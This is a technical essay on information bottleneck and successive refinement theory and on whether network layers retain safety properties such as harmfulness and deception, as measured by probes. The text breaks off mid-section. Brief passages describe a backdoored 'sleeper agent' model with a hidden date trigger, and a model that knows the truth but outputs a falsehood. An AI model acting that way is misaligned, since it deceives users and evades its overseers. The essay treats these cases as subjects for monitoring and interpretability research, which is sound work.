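# Information bottleneck, successive refinement, and what a network's middle layers retain about safety-relevant properties

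## What does it mean for a layer to retain a safety-relevant property?

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using weights set by training. Some of the intermediate lists contain facts about the input that matter for safety, such as that a user is asking for help with a crime or that a sentence is false. Researchers can read these facts from a network's middle layers, more easily at some depths than at others, and it would be useful to predict which facts will be readable at which depths.

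Two ideas from information theory might help us understand a network's layers. The information bottleneck, introduced in 1999, is the problem of compressing a signal while keeping as much information as possible about something else the signal helps to predict. Successive refinement means describing a signal coarsely and then adding detail, with no loss of efficiency at either stage. A stack of layers resembles both, since each layer further reworks the same input. But whether either theory explains what a layer retains depends on what "retain" means, and its three senses can give three different answers for the same layer.

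### Layers, residual streams and probes

In the plainest kind of network, the feed-forward network, layer ℓ multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a matrix of weights A_ℓ, adds a list of offsets b_ℓ, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function σ. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, write this as

φ_ℓ(x) = σ(A_ℓ φ_{ℓ−1}(x) + b_ℓ), with φ_0(x) = x.

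Capital X is the input as a random variable, drawn from the population of inputs the network receives. The representation at depth ℓ is T_ℓ = φ_ℓ(X), where a larger ℓ means later in the network. Y is the target the network is trained to predict, such as the class of an image or, for a language model, the next token (a word or a piece of one).

Most language models are transformers, which hold one vector for each token position. At each layer, an attention module moves information between positions, a small feed-forward block (the MLP) transforms each position on its own, and the layer adds both outputs to the old vector instead of replacing it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at layer ℓ as the token's initial embedding plus everything that attention modules and MLPs have added up to that point. This running sum is called the residual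 stream, a description that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Addition does not guarantee that old content survives, because a later component can add the negative of what an earlier one added.

T_ℓ could mean the layer's full state or only the vector of the last token. In the usual left-to-right language model, the vector at a position depends only on the text up to that position, so *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) collects the vectors of all positions into one matrix, which is the layer's full state. Many experiments look only at the last token's vector, which is much smaller.

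The standard tool for reading a layer is the linear probe. A researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, records the vector h at some layer, and fits a simple classifier, softmax(Wh + b), that predicts the label from h. The network's weights stay fixed, so probing does not change the representations being measured. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. An even simpler method subtracts the average vector for examples without the property from the average for examples with it, then scores new inputs by how far they lie along the resulting direction.

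### The property S

S denotes the safety-relevant property that a layer may or may not retain, such as whether the text contains a harmful request, whether a statement in it is false, or whether the model is deceiving its user. The survey of earlier work in *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists truthfulness among the properties that probes have recovered from the residual stream.

Harmfulness and falsehood are properties of the input, so a person with the text and a reference library can label them without looking at the model. Deception is a property of the model's internal state. Two models can output the same wrong sentence, one because it lacks the right answer and the other even though it represents the right answer internally, and only the second could be deceiving anyone.

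The difference is smaller than it looks, because a network with fixed weights computes the same internal states from the same text every time. A language model usually samples its next token from the probabilities it has computed, but the chosen token then joins the text and becomes part of X. So whatever in the model's state makes an answer deceptive is also a function of X, though the function is specific to that model. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden dangerous policy when it gives 2024. The date in the text determines S for that model, but not for a model without the planted trigger.

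The same mathematics therefore applies to all three properties, but labels are much harder to get for deception. Even the text of a request may not show whether it is harmful, since the same question about a poison can come from a novelist or a murderer. In that case X leaves some uncertainty about S that no layer can remove.

### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a property S that takes each value s with probability p(s), it is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A harmfulness label that is positive for one request in a hundred has only about 0.08 bits, because guessing "harmless" is nearly always right.

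The mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that observing B removes, where H(A) is the entropy of A and H(A|B) is the average entropy left in A after observing B. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains it with Alice sending Bob a message over a noisy telephone line. Bob gains the entropy of the message minus the uncertainty he still has after hearing it. Suppose Alice reports the toss of a fair coin and Bob mishears her 11% of the time. He starts with one bit of uncertainty and is left with about half a bit, so he gains about half a bit of information.

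Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is how much B reveals about A to someone who already knows C. It can be larger than the unconditional mutual information, I(A;B). For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and A is whether they match. The first coin alone gives 0 bits about A, but it gives 1 bit to someone who has seen the second coin.

Now let Bob pass on what he heard to Carol over an equally bad line. What Carol hears depends on Alice's coin only through what Bob heard, and this makes the three a Markov chain, A – B – C. In bits, the condition is that I(A;C|B) = 0: to someone who knows what Bob heard, Carol's version adds nothing about the coin. Carol ends up with about 0.29 bits where Bob had 0.5. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which holds that no processing step can add information about the source: if A – B – C, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). The proof is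 short. The information that B and C jointly hold about A comes out the same whichever of them one counts first, so

I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

In a Markov chain A → B → C, I(A;C|B) is zero, so the information about A lost from B to C equals I(A;B|C), which cannot be negative. In the telephone example, the loss is 0.21 bits.

A feed-forward network is a long version of the same telephone line. Each layer computes its numbers from the layer before and from nothing else, which gives the chain S – X – T_1 – … – T_L and with it

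I(S;X) ≥ I(S;T_1) ≥ … ≥ I(S;T_L).

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write this out for the target Y, and the same argument applies to the property S. Between layers ℓ and ℓ+1, the network loses I(S;T_ℓ|T_{ℓ+1}) of information about S.

For a transformer, the inequality holds only if T_ℓ is the full matrix of all positions. The last token's vectors alone do not form a Markov chain, because attention makes its vector at layer ℓ+1 depend on other positions at layer ℓ. If a harmful request ends in a question mark, the last position starts as the embedding of a question mark, with almost no information about S, but several layers later it may contain a great deal. A rising curve at the last token therefore doesn't violate the inequality, and anyone testing an information-theoretic account against probe results needs to check which T_ℓ the probe took as input.

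### Present, usable, used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" into states that carry information, states that hold it in a form some reader could use, and states that the system actually uses. A layer can retain a safety-relevant property in the same three senses.

In Shannon's sense, a property S is **present** in a layer to the extent that I(S;T_ℓ) is above zero, and the layer retains all the information the input X contains about S if I(S;T_ℓ) = I(S;X). In a standard left-to-right transformer, the full state of every layer almost surely meets this second condition, because no layer maps two different prompts to the same state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last token. The model's components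 are such smooth functions of the weights that the weight settings at which two given prompts collide form a set of zero volume. Random initialisation misses that set with probability one, and gradient descent never moves the weights into it. The result extends to earlier layers because later states are computed from earlier ones, so two prompts with the same full state at any layer would also have the same final vector. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models without a collision, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the states of a single layer.

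It follows that if the text determines S, then I(S;T_ℓ) = H(S) at every depth. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the language model BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), where they showed that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. The equality can fail if different prompts are merged, which can happen when the numbers are rounded coarsely (quantization) or two tokens have identical embeddings. The proof also assumes smooth activation functions. Still, in an ordinary model the amount of information about S is the same at every layer, so it cannot explain why a property is easy to find at one layer and hard to find at another.

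A layer retains S in the **usable** sense if a simple reader can extract S from it, which is usually what people want to know. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, though a linear reader can pick that identity out only after much more processing. Alain and Bengio print a picture of a lion next to a dump of its raw bytes. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the picture. Retention in this sense can increase with depth, because later layers can rearrange information that earlier layers held in an awkward form. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) works with a formal version, usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. The answer then depends on the family, just as whether an encrypted file is readable depends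 on whether the reader has the key.

A probe measures usable information directly but gives only a lower bound on Shannon information. Pimentel and colleagues show that I(S;T_ℓ) is at least H(S) minus the probe's average prediction loss in bits, so a poor probe score may mean that S is absent or that the probe is weak. In their data, Finnish part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.17 bits. A probe on BERT's vectors left 0.25 bits of that unexplained, while a probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, left 0.19. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information about the tags as fastText's, but the probe, trained on limited data, extracted less of it from BERT's vectors.

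Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most powerful probe available, against the common advice to keep probes simple. They are right if the goal is to estimate Shannon information. But simple probes make sense for finding out what is easy to extract from a layer, because a strong enough probe may compute the property itself. Pimentel and colleagues concede that ease of extraction is a separate matter, which their measure does not capture. To check whether a probe is too powerful, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the layer.

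A layer can hold S in a readable form without the network **using** it. To find out whether the network relies on S, a researcher has to intervene. Amnesic probing deletes the probe's direction w from the vector, replacing h by h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and checks whether the model's output changes. Activation patching copies the component along w from a run on an input that has the property into a run on one that lacks it, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. A clear effect is good evidence of use, provided that the edit left other information alone. Finding no effect after deletion is weaker evidence that S is unused because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy of S elsewhere. Use is also relative to a task. Under Harding's criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, the system has to use the information to perform a particular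 task. A model might rely on the harmfulness of a request when deciding whether to refuse it but not when translating it into French.

So the answers for a single layer and property can be yes, no and no. Which answer matters depends on the purpose. For a monitor that flags dangerous inputs, S only has to be usable. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent probe this way, arguing that it only has to detect the trigger's effect, whether or not the direction it reads plays any part in the model's behaviour. Changing that behaviour by editing a layer requires S to be used there.

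To explain retention, the information bottleneck would have to predict, from the statistics of X, Y and S, how many bits about S remain after a layer compresses X to a given size. It would also have to predict that properties that help predict Y last longer than those that don't. Successive refinement would have to predict when a late layer's coarse description can be part of an earlier layer's finer one without either using more bits than it needs, and therefore which details of X are lost first as depth increases. Both predictions are about Shannon information, but nearly all the evidence about safety properties comes from probes.

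## What does the information bottleneck keep, and what does it drop?

Lossy compression requires deciding which details of a signal matter. In rate-distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, an engineer decides by choosing a distortion function, which scores how bad it is to replace one signal with another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, object that nobody knows the right function for a signal such as speech. A transcript is far smaller than the recording and preserves every word, but it loses the speaker's voice, so whether it is a good compression depends on whether the listener wants the words or the speaker's identity. Tishby et al. instead name a second variable, Y, and count a detail of the signal X as relevant to the extent that it helps predict Y.

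### The objective and the information curve

An encoder is a rule q(t|x) that gives the probability of assigning code t to input x. A hard encoder always assigns the same code to the same input, while a soft encoder chooses partly at random. Because the encoder has access only to X, the variables form a Markov chain, Y – X – T. Tishby and colleagues look for the encoder that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(Y;T).

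The information bottleneck minimizes I(X;T) − βI(Y;T), where I(X;T) is the number of bits T holds about the input and I(Y;T) is the number it holds about the target. At β = 0, the best encoder gives every input the same code. As β grows without limit, it preserves every distinction that helps predict Y. Another version sets a minimum for I(Y;T) and makes I(X;T) as small as possible. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy start from that version and note that Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied the same problem in 1975 for a different purpose.

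The information curve plots the largest attainable I(Y;T) against I(X;T). Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, describe it as the limit on what any information-processing system could achieve for a given X and Y. It starts at zero, rises ever less steeply, and levels off at I(X;Y), the limit that the data processing inequality sets. At the point that a given β selects, the slope is 1/β. So β works like an exchange rate: one more bit about X is worth its cost only if it brings at least 1/β bits about Y. (If X determines Y outright, the rising part is a straight line and β no longer selects a point on it.)

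### Solving for the encoder

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a condition that every optimal encoder satisfies:

q(t|x) = [q(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ q(y|t)]).

Z(x,β) normalizes the probabilities for each x so that they add up to one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p log(p/q) with natural logarithms, measures how much worse predictions get when they use the probabilities q instead of the true probabilities p. The formula therefore tends to assign an input x to codes that make nearly the same prediction about Y as x itself does, and among equally good codes it favors the common ones. Raising β makes the assignment more deterministic. Tishby and colleagues point out that they derived this divergence rather than assuming it, so the choice of Y determines the distortion function, which rate-distortion theory had left the engineer to choose.

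The equation doesn't give the encoder directly, because q(t) and q(y|t) on the right-hand side depend on the encoder too:

q(t) = Σ_x p(x) q(t|x), and q(y|t) = Σ_x p(y|x) q(t|x) p(x) / q(t).

The remedy is to guess an encoder, compute q(t) and q(y|t) from it, put them into the first equation to get a better encoder, and repeat. Every step lowers the same quantity, which has a lower limit, so the procedure converges, but it may converge to a solution that isn't optimal. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, stresses that satisfying the equations is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and that some of their solutions lie below the information curve.

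The algorithm needs the full table of probabilities p(x,y), which is feasible for small problems. A separate solution exists when X and Y are jointly Gaussian. For complicated distributions, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy judge that solving the problem seems impossible, even numerically. Nobody can compute the optimal encoder for English text and compare it with a transformer layer, so for language models the theory provides only general properties of optimal encoders.

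### Bifurcations

As β rises, the optimal encoder changes smoothly over long stretches. At certain critical values, it begins to separate inputs that it had merged, so it needs more codes. These changes are called bifurcations, and Tishby and colleagues describe them as forming a hierarchy of finer and finer groupings. Sometimes a new code appears gradually, but Agmon shows that the solution can also jump. The iterative algorithm converges very slowly near bifurcations. For a target with two values, *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives the convergence time as proportional to 1/(1 − βλ₂), where λ₂ is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the current solution, so the time goes to infinity as β approaches 1/λ₂.

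Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, showed that the current encoder becomes unstable when β reaches 1/ρ². Here ρ is the largest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the target among inputs that share a code, using the code for which that correlation is largest. Each transition therefore adds the strongest relationship between X and Y that T does not yet contain, and later transitions add weaker ones. The Gaussian case works the same way: Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005) found that the information curve consists of smooth segments, one for each number of dimensions that the optimal encoder keeps.

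Wu and Fischer tested their condition on image classifiers. They trained a separate network for each value of β on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% label noise. Accuracy rose in jumps as β increased, and the condition predicted the prominent jumps. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it predicted when the networks would start to learn new classes. These results are good evidence that the theory describes networks trained on the bottleneck objective, but much weaker evidence about ordinary networks, whose loss contains no term for I(X;T).

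### What T holds about a property it was not optimised for

The safety-relevant property S appears nowhere in the objective. Even so, the equation for the encoder limits what T can contain about it.

Let M be the predictive distribution p(y|x), which lists the probability of each possible target y given an input x. In the encoder equation, x appears only in the divergence and in Z, and both depend on x only through p(y|x). Two inputs with the same M therefore have the same probability of being assigned each code t, so we can write q(t|m) instead of q(t|x).

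Now suppose that M is known to equal m, and someone also reveals S. Since the encoder works from X alone,

q(t|s,m) = Σ_x q(t|x) p(x|s,m) = q(t|m) Σ_x p(x|s,m) = q(t|m).

Learning S has changed nothing about T, so S – M – T is a Markov chain. The data processing inequality then gives

I(S;T) ≤ I(S;M).

An optimal T can contain information about S only to the extent that S shows up in the predictions about Y.

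The result doesn't depend on solving the equations. Xu and Zheng (2025), in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*, prove for finite alphabets that an optimal encoder depends on X only through a summary that is sufficient for Y, meaning that it keeps all the information X has about Y. M is such a summary. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, extends the theorem to continuous variables. The paper also shows that replacing any encoder's code probabilities for each input with their average over all inputs with the same M leaves I(Y;T) unchanged and lowers I(X;T) by I(X;T|M), the number of bits the encoder used to distinguish inputs with identical predictions.

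This accounting also covers encoders that are only nearly optimal, which matters because no trained network would be exactly optimal. Armstrong shows that if an encoder's score is within δ of the best possible, then I(X;T|M) is at most δ. It follows that

I(S;T) ≤ I(S;M) + I(S;T|M) ≤ I(S;M) + I(X;T|M) ≤ I(S;M) + δ.

So an encoder that misses the optimum by a tenth of a bit can hold at most a tenth of a bit more about S than the bound allows for an optimal encoder. But δ can be very large. If a transformer layer's full state identifies the prompt, the layer keeps all H(X|M) bits of detail irrelevant to Y, and the bound doesn't limit what it holds about S.

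M is also the smallest summary that keeps all the information about Y. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) proves that any T which keeps everything about Y must determine M, and that this requires at least H(M) bits when Y has finitely many classes. If Y has K classes, M has at most K − 1 dimensions. For a yes-or-no target, M is a single number, and an optimal T can contain only the information about S that this number carries. For a language model, M is much richer, and its richness depends on whether Y is the next token or the whole continuation.

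I(S;M) is a ceiling, and T may hold far less than the ceiling allows. How much less depends on how S relates to M.

**If S is independent of M**, then I(S;M) = 0 and an optimal T holds no information about S at any β. Armstrong gives an example where the input is one useful bit and d random ones. Copying the random bits into T uses d extra bits and adds no information about the target.

An encoder tuned to predict Y may keep a property S even if S is independent of Y. Suppose S records whether an input is ambiguous, so that p(Y=1) is 0.95 or 0.05 for clear inputs and 0.6 or 0.4 for ambiguous ones, with all four values equally common. Knowing S alone doesn't help predict whether Y is 0 or 1, but M determines S. The encoder may keep S because setting the right confidence for each input lowers the prediction loss.

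Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply the independent case to a safety problem. A classifier trained only on X-rays gains nothing from recording that its input is an X-ray, since this does not help to tell one disease from another. They prove that an optimal bottleneck drops such domain features, which are needed to notice that an input is not an X-ray. In their experiments, a pretrained image network fine-tuned on single-domain data had a false positive rate of 38.9% at detecting images from other domains, at a true positive rate of 95%. A detector using features from a pretrained network without fine-tuning had a false positive rate of 0.9%.

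The gap is in the predicted direction, but the collapse was far from complete, since a detector with no domain information would have had a rate of 95%. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Part of the gap could also come from domain information that survived in a form the detectors could not use.

**If S is a function of M**, then I(S;M) = H(S), and the bound allows T to hold all of S. S is a function of M if it is the target itself, or if the predictions differ between every input with the property and every input without it. As β grows, T approaches a full copy of M, which determines S. At any particular β, though, T may still merge inputs that differ in S if their predictions differ only slightly.

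**S is correlated with M.** Suppose the target M depends only on a bit A, and S matches A for 89% of inputs. If the encoder keeps A, its output T holds roughly half a bit of information about S. No value of β can raise that figure, because M contains nothing about S beyond what A does. A probe trained to find S in T would do fairly well, but it would be detecting A, so it would fail on inputs where A and S differ.

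### A two-bit example

The middle case is the most worrying one for safety, because the bound gives no warning of a loss. It is easy to work through in full. Let X consist of two independent fair bits, A and S. A could be the topic of a request, which largely decides the target, and S could be a harmfulness flag that shifts it slightly:

| A | S | p(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
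| 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

All four probabilities differ, so M determines S and the ceiling I(S;M) is one full bit. The hard encoders worth comparing are these:

| T contains | I(X;T) | I(Y;T) | I(S;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S alone | 1 | 0.007 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| A and S | 2 | 0.552 | 1 |

Given A, the entropy of Y is 0.469 bits, since Y agrees with A 90% of the time. Knowing S as well reduces it to 0.448 bits. Keeping S takes one bit, the same as A, but adds only about 0.021 bits of information about Y. S is therefore worth keeping only if 0.021β exceeds 1, so β must be above about 48, compared with about 1.9 for A.

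The same numbers describe the training loss. The best predictor that ignores S would have an average loss of 0.469 bits, compared with 0.448 for the best one that uses S. Both would be equally accurate, because S affects only how confident the guess should be. The best guess is Y = 1 whenever A = 1, whatever S is.

Soft encoders do better than hard ones at most values of β. At β = 2, the iterative algorithm gives two codes for this example. Inputs with (A,S) = (1,1) go to one of them 96% of the time, and inputs with (1,0) go to the same one 92% of the time. T then holds 0.69 bits about X and 0.40 about Y, for a score of −0.12, which is better than the −0.06 from keeping A outright. T also holds about 0.001 bits about S, because the slightly more predictive inputs get slightly more reliable codes. By β = 10, the encoder is practically identical to A, and T no longer holds this trace of S.

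Wu and Fischer's condition locates the transitions. When T is constant, the largest squared correlation between X and Y is 0.65, so the encoder begins to learn at β = 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Once T equals A, the remaining correlation is between S and Y among inputs with the same A. This correlation is 1/6 and its square is 1/36, so T = A becomes unstable at β = 36. The optimal encoder therefore starts to separate inputs by S at or before β = 36. At β = 48, where the hard encoders tie, the best soft encoder already retains roughly half a bit about S.

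The example also contradicts the same paper's conjecture that there are at most |Y| − 1 transitions, where |Y| is the number of classes. Y has two values here, so the conjecture allows only one transition. But T has two codes at β = 10 and needs four to hold everything about Y, so there must be at least one more transition.

For β between about 10 and the mid-thirties, an optimal T contains almost no information about S, even though the input determines S, S affects the target, and the bound allows a full bit about it. As compression increases from a full copy of X, T loses S long before A. Whether a network's later layers behave like encoders with a smaller β is a separate question, but if they did, the properties with little effect on the training loss would be the first to disappear with depth.

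"Little effect" here means little effect per bit used to record the property, so rare properties are not necessarily at a disadvantage. Suppose S is positive for one input in a hundred, and p(Y=1) is 0.99 for those inputs and 0.5 for all others. Recording S gives only 0.009 bits about Y, less than half of what it gave in the two-bit example. But recording S also takes only 0.08 bits, so the threshold β is about 9. A rare property that strongly changes the right answer can be kept when a common one that barely changes it is dropped. The properties at risk of being dropped are those that the training target hardly reflects, such as a hidden intention behind a request that calls for much the same reply either way.

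### Naming S in the objective

Someone who wants T to keep or lose S can also put S into the objective. Chechik and Tishby (2002), in *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, start from the observation that data often contain several competing structures, and that it can be easier to specify what is irrelevant than what is relevant. With S as the variable to remove, their encoder minimises

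I(X;T) − β [I(Y;T) − γ I(S;T)],

where γ sets how heavily information about S counts against T. The solution has the same form as before, with an extra term in the exponent:

q(t|x) ∝ q(t) · exp(−β (D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ q(y|t)] − γ D_KL[p(s|x) ‖ q(s|t)])).

The encoder now assigns each input x to codes t for which p(y|t) is close to p(y|x) and p(s|t) is far from p(s|x). Chechik and Tishby derive the equations by assuming that Y and S are independent given X. They also extend the method to any number of variables to keep or remove, each with its own weight, so the same formula can be used to preserve a property. Since the encoder now depends on p(s|x) as well as p(y|x), the Markov chain S – M – T no longer holds, and I(S;M) is no longer an upper bound on I(S;T).

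In the two-bit example, suppose the objective gives each bit about S a weight of κ and each bit about Y a weight of 1. Keeping S alongside A is then worthwhile when β(0.021 + κ) exceeds 1. At β = 5, the ordinary bottleneck drops S, but a κ of 0.18 is enough to keep it.

Removing a property can also remove useful information when the two overlap. In the earlier case where S matches A 89% of the time and only A affects Y, with the same 90% reliability, keeping A retains 0.531 bits about Y and 0.5 bits about S. With γ = 1, the net benefit is 0.031 bits, so the hard encoder T = A does better than keeping nothing only when β is above about 32, compared with 1.9 without the penalty on S.

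Chechik and Tishby tried the method on posts from two very similar newsgroups, one about PC hardware and one about Mac hardware. They grouped the words in the posts, then sorted the posts by those word groups. The ordinary bottleneck sorted about 55% of posts correctly, not much better than chance. When they supplied posts from science newsgroups as examples of irrelevant structure, accuracy rose to about 63%, a modest gain on a small problem. They warn that with this addition the algorithm no longer always converges, because the problem may have no feasible solution for some values of γ.

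The privacy funnel leaves out the target altogether. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a user who wants to share data X with an analyst without revealing a private fact S that correlates with it. The user releases a distorted version T, chosen to

minimise I(S;T) subject to I(X;T) ≥ R.

A bottleneck with S as its target would make I(S;T) large and I(X;T) small, and the funnel does the reverse. The funnel problem is not convex, so Makhdoumi and colleagues use a greedy method. It starts with a separate code for every input and repeatedly merges the two codes whose merger removes the most information about S, as long as T still holds at least R bits about X. This method may not find the best overall solution.

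They also prove that a low I(S;T) limits how much T can help any adversary guess S, which a probe cannot guarantee. If an adversary's loss for a bad guess is at most c, seeing T can reduce its expected loss by at most 2√2 · c · √I(S;T), with information measured in nats.

Sometimes a representation T can hold information about X and leak none about the sensitive variable S, which Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) call perfect privacy in *Bottleneck Problems*. In the two-bit example, T = A achieves this, and so does a T that records only whether A and S match. But as with the two tossed coins, a reader who also knows A can work out S from the second T, so perfect privacy in one representation does not protect against a reader who can combine it with another.

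## When can a coarse description be built into a finer one?

The information bottleneck treats each level of compression as a separate problem. But a feed-forward network computes each layer from the one before, so a coarse late layer can contain only information that a finer early layer already held. The best coarse description might not meet that condition. Communication engineers face the same problem in reverse order when they send a rough image over a slow line and later send extra bits to sharpen it. The two messages together might not be as good as one message of the same total length.

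### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory makes "good" precise. The distortion function d(x, x̂), which scores a reconstruction x̂ of x, could be the squared error (x − x̂)², for example, or the Hamming distortion, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The rate is the number of bits the sender spends per sample. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all p(x̂|x) with average distortion at most D.

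Shannon proved that a long block of n independent samples can be described to within an average distortion of D using about nR(D) bits, and that no scheme can do this with fewer. A description is optimal if it reaches this limit.

Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, asked whether a sender can stop a transmission at any point without loss of optimality. The sender first describes the block at rate R₁, which gives distortion D₁, and then adds R₂ − R₁ bits per sample, which lowers the distortion to D₂. They call a problem successively refinable if R₁ = R(D₁) and R₂ = R(D₂) are achievable together for every pair of distortions. The definition extends to any number of stages. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) states the multi-stage version for compressing a language model's weights, where the first part of a single stored code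 should be the best low-precision version of the model.

### One Gaussian number, and then many

Equitz and Cover begin with a single number X drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and measure squared error. With one bit, the sender does best by reporting the sign of X. The receiver then guesses the average value for that sign, about +0.80 or −0.80, and the average squared error is 0.3634.

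With two bits, the best scheme divides the line into four regions, with cuts at 0 and about ±0.98. Since it keeps the cut at 0, the sender can transmit the sign first and the other bit later. With three bits, the best scheme has eight regions, with cuts at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. The region from 0.50 to 1.05 contains the old cut at 0.98, so someone who has already sent the best two-bit description can't turn it into the best three-bit one by adding a bit.

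The loss is very small. Keeping the two-bit regions and splitting each one as well as possible gives an error of about 0.0348, compared with 0.0345 for the best three-bit scheme. Still, the example might suggest that refinement without loss is rare.

For long blocks of Gaussian samples, however, it is always possible. With variance σ² and squared error, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D).

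If the variance is 1, an error of 1/4 takes 1 bit per sample and an error of 1/16 takes 2 bits. (One bit gives a lower error here than the 0.3634 above because a code for the whole block can use regions that fit together better than separate cuts along each axis.) After the first message, the receiver's remaining error behaves like fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1/4. Reducing that to 1/16 takes ½ log₂(4) = 1 bit per sample, so the addendum needs exactly the difference between the two optimal rates.

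In Equitz and Cover's code for this case, the sender and receiver share a list of 2ⁿ random coarse sequences, whose entries have variance 3/4, and a list of 2ⁿ random corrections, whose entries have variance 3/16. The sender transmits the index of the coarse sequence nearest to the data, then the index of the correction that brings the sum nearest to the data. The two variances and the remaining mean squared error of 1/16 add up to 1, the variance of the data. For blocks of 20 samples, the two-stage search takes about two million comparisons, whereas a one-stage code at the same final rate would need about a trillion.

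### The Markov condition

Let C be the coarse reconstruction, with distortion D_C, and F the fine one, with the smaller distortion D_F. Equitz and Cover's theorem is that refinement from D_C to D_F without loss is possible if and only if there are reconstructions C and F that meet three conditions:

- C is optimal for its distortion, so I(X;C) = R(D_C).
- F is optimal for its distortion, so I(X;F) = R(D_F).
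- X – F – C is a Markov chain.

The chain puts F next to the source X, even though the sender transmits C first. Anyone who has F could therefore produce C from it, perhaps with some added randomness, without looking at X again. This condition is easy to meet on its own, since one can always blur a fine description into some coarse one. It is harder to meet when C must also be the best description at its own rate.

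Both directions of the proof rest on the identity behind the data processing inequality, applied here to X, C and F:

I(X;C) + I(X;F|C) = I(X;F) + I(X;C|F).

**Refinement works if the chain X – F – C exists.** In that case C adds nothing about X once F is known, so I(X;C|F) = 0. Then I(X;F|C) = R(D_F) − R(D_C), which is exactly the number of bits available for the addendum.

The code starts with 2^{nR(D_C)} coarse sequences drawn at random from the distribution of C. Each has a list of 2^{n[R(D_F) − R(D_C)]} fine sequences drawn from the distribution of F given C. The sender transmits the index of the coarse sequence closest to the data, then the index of the closest fine sequence in its list. Finding a good match takes about 2^{nI(X;F|C)} fine sequences per coarse one, and each list is just long enough. The sequences form a tree, with coarse descriptions near the root and fine ones at the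 leaves. Equitz and Cover derive the guarantee from an earlier theorem by El Gamal and Cover about sending several descriptions of the same source to different receivers.

**If refinement works, the chain exists.** Suppose a two-stage scheme reaches both limits. A receiver who has both messages can produce both C and F, so the total rate has to cover everything the two hold about X:

R(D_F) ≥ I(X;C,F) = I(X;F) + I(X;C|F) ≥ I(X;F) ≥ R(D_F).

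The line begins and ends with the same quantity, so every step in it must be an equality. I(X;C|F) must therefore be zero, which is the Markov condition, and F must be optimal. The same reasoning applied to the first message alone shows that C is optimal. To go from whole blocks to single samples in the first inequality, Equitz and Cover use a theorem of Ahlswede's about schemes that waste no rate. Their full version has another term, for overlap between the addendum and the first message, which must also be zero, so the addendum cannot repeat anything the receiver already has.

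Koshelev studied this problem in the Soviet Union from the late 1970s under the name "divisibility", and had already shown that the Markov condition is sufficient. Equitz and Cover acknowledged this in a 1993 note. They had proved that the condition is also necessary, and found a problem that fails it. Zhou and Motani (2023), in *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding*, add that the theorem still holds when the two stages use different distortion functions. This matters for any comparison with a network, because two layers may not be good by the same standard.

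### Problems that are refinable

The Gaussian source with squared error meets the condition. Adding independent Gaussian noise with variance D_C − D_F to C gives F, and adding further independent Gaussian noise with variance D_F gives X. Each step has the right distribution, and the chain holds by construction.

A similar construction works for a Laplacian source, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, if the distortion is the absolute error |x − x̂|. Halving the error takes one bit, as it does for the root-mean-square error of a Gaussian. The construction gets from C to F by leaving C unchanged with probability (D_F/D_C)² and otherwise adding Laplacian noise with mean absolute size D_C, so a quarter of the samples need no correction when the second message halves the error.

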